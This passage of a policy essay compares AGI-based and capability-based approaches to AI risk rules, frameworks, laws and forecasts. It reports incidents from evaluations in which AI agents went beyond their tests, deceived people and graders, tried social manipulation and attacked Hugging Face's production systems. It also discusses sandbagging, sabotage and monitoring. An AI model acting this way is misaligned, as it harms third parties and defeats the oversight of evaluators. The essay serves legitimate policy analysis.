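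AISI does blame itself for one failure that a capability score could have prevented. It had allowed internet access when models were weaker and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as they improved.

### How much was due to the test

Both incidents happened in tests that made such conduct more likely. The developers' filters against hacking were off because the evaluators wanted to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's agents faced exercises that were impossible to complete. In several of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the test. Nobody had told AISI's agents to leave real people alone, and AISI doesn't know to what extent the agent believed the people it was deceiving were part of a fictional exercise. OpenAI calls its case an outlier that needed several unlikely conditions at once.

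These facts are good reasons not to apply the rates to ordinary products. Ten runs in 122 is very little evidence of how a customer's coding assistant will behave. But faulty tasks don't fully explain the conduct, since AISI also saw it in some runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed to succeed. The most capable models also spend their first months in these settings, inside companies, often without the safeguards that customers get, and large-scale training will always include some broken tasks.

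In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) describes what the agents did more simply as "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. In a personal essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, called the attack a major warning shot. One reader replied by suggesting that the agents were just trying very hard to complete a task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it.

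That may well be right, but it doesn't make the conduct less dangerous. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking works the same way, since power is useful for many tasks. The simpler description does limit what anyone can infer about the agents' motives. They showed no sign of wanting to hurt people or to keep power for its own sake, and the investigation at OpenAI didn't cover whether they would have done anything worse.

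Wijk and colleagues found agents writing that their instructions didn't authorise them to touch Hugging Face's systems. This contradicts one popular version of the harmless reading, reported earlier by Fortune (2026) in late July, in which the AI didn't know it was hacking and was only completing a task.

OpenAI restricted the inquiry to a period ending on 13 July and could remove confidential details from the published text. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and the investigators couldn't rule out that some had misled them. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the classification of motives.

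### Mueller's objection

In *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025), Milton Mueller, who has studied information technology policy for four decades, argues that "AGI" is an empty construct and that claims about machines acting autonomously rest on laboratory anecdotes. According to Georgia Tech, his university, he also thinks that society shapes how far AI can go and that what policymakers should do depends on the particular application.

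The incidents of 2026 weaken the point about anecdotes. In one, about 700 agents attacked a real company's production systems, and the victim, the developer and outside investigators have all documented the attack. However, it began in a laboratory, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

Whether the incidents count against Mueller also depends on what "autonomously" means. The agents were autonomous in the sense that nobody directed each step and they chose a target their operators would have forbidden. But if the word means having ultimate aims of one's own, the incidents are little evidence against Mueller, because the agents were trying to pass a test that people had set. Even those that gave up their own chances in order to help others may have been repeating behavior learned in training.

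His view that people shape the outcome fits the OpenAI case fairly well, because people set impossible exercises, gave thousands of agents a shared service and decided not to stop a suspicious run. It is harder to see how regulation by application would have helped, because the same tendency appeared in work on a spreadsheet, a protein file and a hacking exercise. A regulator responsible for only one of these would have seen only part of it.

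The incidents don't make "AGI" a more useful term. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) describes its definitions as "all over the map", and the models involved were not AGI by most of them. Wijk and colleagues found GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement much worse than a human researcher's when it helped with their inquiry, and thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. The attackers had similar weaknesses. They spent days trying to deceive a grader that didn't exist, and one gave the others about forty seconds to object to a plan before going ahead.

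Yet these models were broad enough to read a research paper, draw the wrong conclusion from it, divide up the work and argue about ethics. That breadth, though well short of AGI, produced conduct that a list of skills would have missed. An analyst waiting for AGI by any demanding definition would have had no reason to worry in July 2026. By the loosest definitions, AGI had arrived with GPT-4 in 2023, but that would not have helped predict what happened three years later.

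## What each lens does to rules, thresholds and forecasts

A company or government that wants to prevent a catastrophe has to decide in advance what will make it act. It could wait until some system counts as AGI, or it could name dangerous skills and test for them. The best-known rules mix the two approaches, naming the skills but applying mainly to general models.

### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

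OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) opens with the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but its thresholds don't depend on whether a model is AGI. It sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High in any of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

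According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring a danger to be measurable makes the framework practical, but it excludes much of what worries people who start from AGI, who fear that a broad system will do something nobody thought to measure. OpenAI keeps a separate list of research categories that don't yet meet the conditions, including long-range autonomy and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

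A framework can also stop tracking a danger. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion, and would have rated a model Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that the company no longer treats mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm. A model could now become far more persuasive without getting any closer to an OpenAI threshold. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that a problem can need a society-wide response and still be the developer's responsibility. Social manipulation is one of Sotala's crucial capabilities, and the Mythos 5 agent in AISI's test tried it when its computer problem proved too hard.

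Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a different list. The table compares the version that took effect on 8 July with OpenAI's framework.

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds, for known and new weapons |
| Hacking | Tracked | No threshold |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Threshold |
| Sabotage by the AI system itself | Research categories | Threshold |
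| Persuasion | Dropped in 2025 | No threshold |

Hacking is the most surprising gap, since Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April because of the model's hacking skill. A company can act on a danger that isn't on its list, but it then relies on its own judgement, and outsiders have no published commitment to hold it to.

Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals independently and conceal what they are doing. Marcus thought access was the critical variable. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a system might influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety. A developer can answer the concern by showing that a system can't commit sabotage unnoticed or that it has no tendency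 to try.

### A named capability that is hard to recognise

The research threshold is the one on Anthropic's list closest to the AGI lens. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress reaches, or seems about to reach, double its previous rate, provided that automation is plausibly a large part of the cause and even faster progress seems likely to follow. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81 (9 × 9). Making every researcher twice as productive might not double the rate of progress.

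Anthropic includes research because it could make all the other threats on the list, "and more", develop very quickly. So this threshold also covers dangers that Anthropic hasn't named.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. It clarified the threshold's definition in April and revised it in July. METR, which had access to non-public data, then examined the company's August assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

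According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amendment to its share prospectus, that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had concluded that this model did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, because the amendment is about the company's future research and the system card is about a single model.

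Critics of the AGI lens complain that nobody can tell when AGI has arrived. The research threshold has much the same problem, even though it is on the capability list. Thresholds for narrower skills are easier to apply. For example, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity after it had found and exploited previously unknown flaws.

### Rules that don't depend on one skill

A threshold also fails if the company underestimates the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke out. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. In August OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. It also required a new kind of monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by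 reward) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This monitoring samples every piece of text a model produces, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to computing costs.

That rule applies whatever the model is working on, so it would cover an agent filling in a spreadsheet as well as one attacking a practice program. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI also wants outside auditors to examine its tests for listed capabilities and for misalignment, and to check its training methods for incentives to deceive. These measures separate a model's tendencies from its skills. Amodei makes the same division in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes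 that misuse depends on a developer's safeguards, while loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains a model and whether the developer can see what the model is doing.

At the end of November OpenAI went further, with Sam Altman proposing limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people. These limits could rise as safety measures and human capabilities improve. Before passing each level, developers would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards, starting with proof that they could monitor the system well enough.

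This is the AGI lens written as a rule, and it needs a measure of general intelligence. OpenAI suggests perplexity as the nearest thing to a model's IQ, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers can calculate perplexity for any language model without deciding which skills are dangerous. But the result depends on which text they choose, and further training can change what a model does with its knowledge without making it much better at predicting text. A model trained on genomes would predict English very badly even if it designed viruses well. A limit based on perplexity could therefore slow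 the development of general systems without restricting a dangerous narrow one.

### Would the law cover a specialised biology model?

Evo 2, one of the models that helped design working viruses, is a good test of how laws treat narrow systems. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters (learned numbers in the model) and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each unit of data, so training this version took roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

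President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, would have covered Evo 2. The order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by its breadth, but it also set provisional compute thresholds above which developers had to report to the government on their training, security and safety tests. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, and the threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Evo 2's training compute was about 22 times the biological threshold but far below the general one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, about a month before Evo 2 came out.

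The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest, as a rough test, that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Evo 2 meets the first condition but not the second. The Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, which it presumes above 10^25 operations, but those duties can't apply to a model that isn't general-purpose. A lawyer could argue that Evo 2 is general because biologists can adapt it to many jobs, which is why Bengio and colleagues call AlphaFold 3 general-purpose. The Commission's test suggests that this argument would probably fail.

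California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, regulates frontier models, which it defines as models trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and trained using more than 10^26 operations. Evo 2 would need about 45 times as much training computation to reach that threshold, and it would probably fail the other conditions anyway.

| Rule | What brings a model under it | Evo 2 |
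|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^23 operations, if the data are mainly biological sequences | Covered |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose rules | Significant generality and a wide range of tasks | Probably not covered |
| California's SB 53 | Generality and more than 10^26 operations | Not covered |

SB 53 is still partly a capability law. The catastrophic risks it covers include expert-level help with biological weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control, but only developers of very large general models have to assess them. The law therefore has the same structure as the companies' frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document that applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to California's law and to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

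The structure is reasonable for hacking, since the strongest known hacking models are large and general, and it spares university laboratories a lot of paperwork. It leaves a gap for biology, which lowering the computation threshold would only partly fill. Evo 1, which also helped to design the new viruses, took on the order of 10^22 operations, so even the revoked order wouldn't have covered it. Rules about data might work better. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and a law could require others to do the same, though someone with a copy of the model could try to train it on the missing data later. Another option is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which doesn't depend on which model produced the design.

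### Forecasts of AGI and forecasts of skills

Governments also use forecasts to decide how soon they need rules. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys specialists and people with good forecasting records, reports that its median expert expects AGI in 2050. Its demanding definition of AGI requires an AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

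The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gives an 80% chance. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5) rather than 50%. The chance would reach 50% some years later, when 62.5% of the conditional probability had accumulated (0.5 ÷ 0.8).

Users of the forecasting website Metaculus give much earlier dates. In late July 2026 they expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The weaker question requires one system to pass a version of the Turing test, answer questions about ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn an old video game. The stronger question requires one system to pass a harder Turing test and tests of knowledge and programming, and to assemble a complicated model car using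 robotic equipment. These tests are not much use for estimating when an AI could break into a power company. The robotic task could delay the stronger date by years without making the world any safer.

The definition of AGI also changes estimates of what happens after it arrives. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster gives weak AGI a 95% chance this century and strong AGI a 60% chance, and that strong AGI always counts as weak AGI too. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if there is strong AGI and 1% if there is only weak AGI. Her estimate of the risk given weak AGI, with or without strong AGI, should then be (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.01) ÷ 0.95, or about 6.7%. If one survey asked about strong AGI and another about weak AGI, her answers of 10% and 6.7% could be reported as a disagreement, even though she holds both views consistently.

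A forecast about a named skill avoids some of this. In a 2025 study, FRI asked experts in biology and biosecurity about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% if an AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The median expert didn't expect that until after 2030. FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it in April 2025.

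The experts' forecast was off by at least five years, but it was precise enough to be proved wrong. A forecast of AGI by 2050 could be just as wrong, and no one might be able to prove it for decades. But o3 was also one of the models in Hong and colleagues' trial, where AI didn't clearly help beginners complete the core laboratory tasks. An AI can have the skill named in a forecast without yet having the effect people feared. The best forecasts for policy would therefore be about what people can do with AI, such as how many beginners could complete those tasks with the newest models.

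### Keeping AI narrow

Some people think the right response to the danger of general systems is not to build them. Karl von Wendt argues in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* (2023) that people could get great benefits from narrower AI without taking that risk. Aguirre thinks AI is most dangerous when it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he proposes laws to prevent that combination. He would cap the computation used to train any model at 10^27 operations, limit how fast a system can run, and make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three.

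If one narrow capability can be enough to cause a catastrophe, these proposals can't guarantee safety. Aguirre's cap is about 450 times the computation used for Evo 2, so a dangerous biology model could stay far below it. He would also sort systems into tiers, with stricter rules for those strong in more of the three properties. A superhuman pathogen designer that is neither autonomous nor general would be strong in only one, so it would be near the bottom. Its rules would depend on its risk and use, so regulators would still have to examine its particular skill to recognise the danger.

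Supporters of narrow AI can answer that they never promised to remove every risk. A design tool mainly helps the few groups that can already carry out the rest of an attack, and governments have experience watching such groups. On this view, keeping AI narrow would remove most of the risk of losing control and make misuse easier to manage, and existing methods such as export controls and DNA screening would deal with the remaining risk.

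This is a good answer if narrow tools stay narrow. Tools for AI research are the hardest case. A program that could only improve other programs would be narrow by most definitions, yet its users could build a general system with it. Companies could also connect many narrow services through a program that plans and coordinates their work, as Drexler's proposal allows. Approving each narrow tool would therefore not be enough to prevent AGI, and a government with that goal would have to regulate what people build with the tools.

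The proposals could also weaken defence, since a government that gave up AGI might lose a faster way to find software flaws or design vaccines. Von Wendt's argument depends on how much of this work narrow tools can do. AlphaFold shows that they can be extremely useful in science, but general models have done very well at finding software flaws.

### The mistakes each lens invites

Someone who uses the AGI lens is likely to wait too long to act. If a minister had read in 2026 that the median expert expected AGI around 2050, she might have put off rules on AI for a decade. But in September of that year, a model that few would call AGI by FRI's definition reached OpenAI's highest danger level for hacking. She might also overlook an AI program for biology, because it would never become general enough to appear in her plans.

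A loose definition of AGI doesn't solve the problem. People who thought GPT-4 was already AGI in 2023 could have demanded emergency measures for a model whose dangerous skills were modest. When no catastrophe followed, the public might have taken later warnings less seriously.

The likely mistake with the capability lens is to treat a list of passed tests as proof of safety. An official who checks only the listed skills could approve a model that has become very good at manipulating people, or one that attacks outside systems when it gets stuck. Companies also have a reason to keep the list short, since every item can delay a product. The list may lag behind the models even when everyone is honest, because someone has to imagine a danger before designing a test for it.

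As a partial remedy, Anthropic's policies use general progress to decide when to look for specific dangers. The 2024 version required a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because they "may miss emerging risks", and required a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. The 2026 version requires a new analysis when Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public.

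A regulator could copy this by treating a large jump in general ability as a reason to test for more things, including how the model behaves when a task is impossible. Specialised models would need a separate trigger based on their field, like the one for biology in the revoked executive order, because their general ability hardly changes as they become more dangerous.
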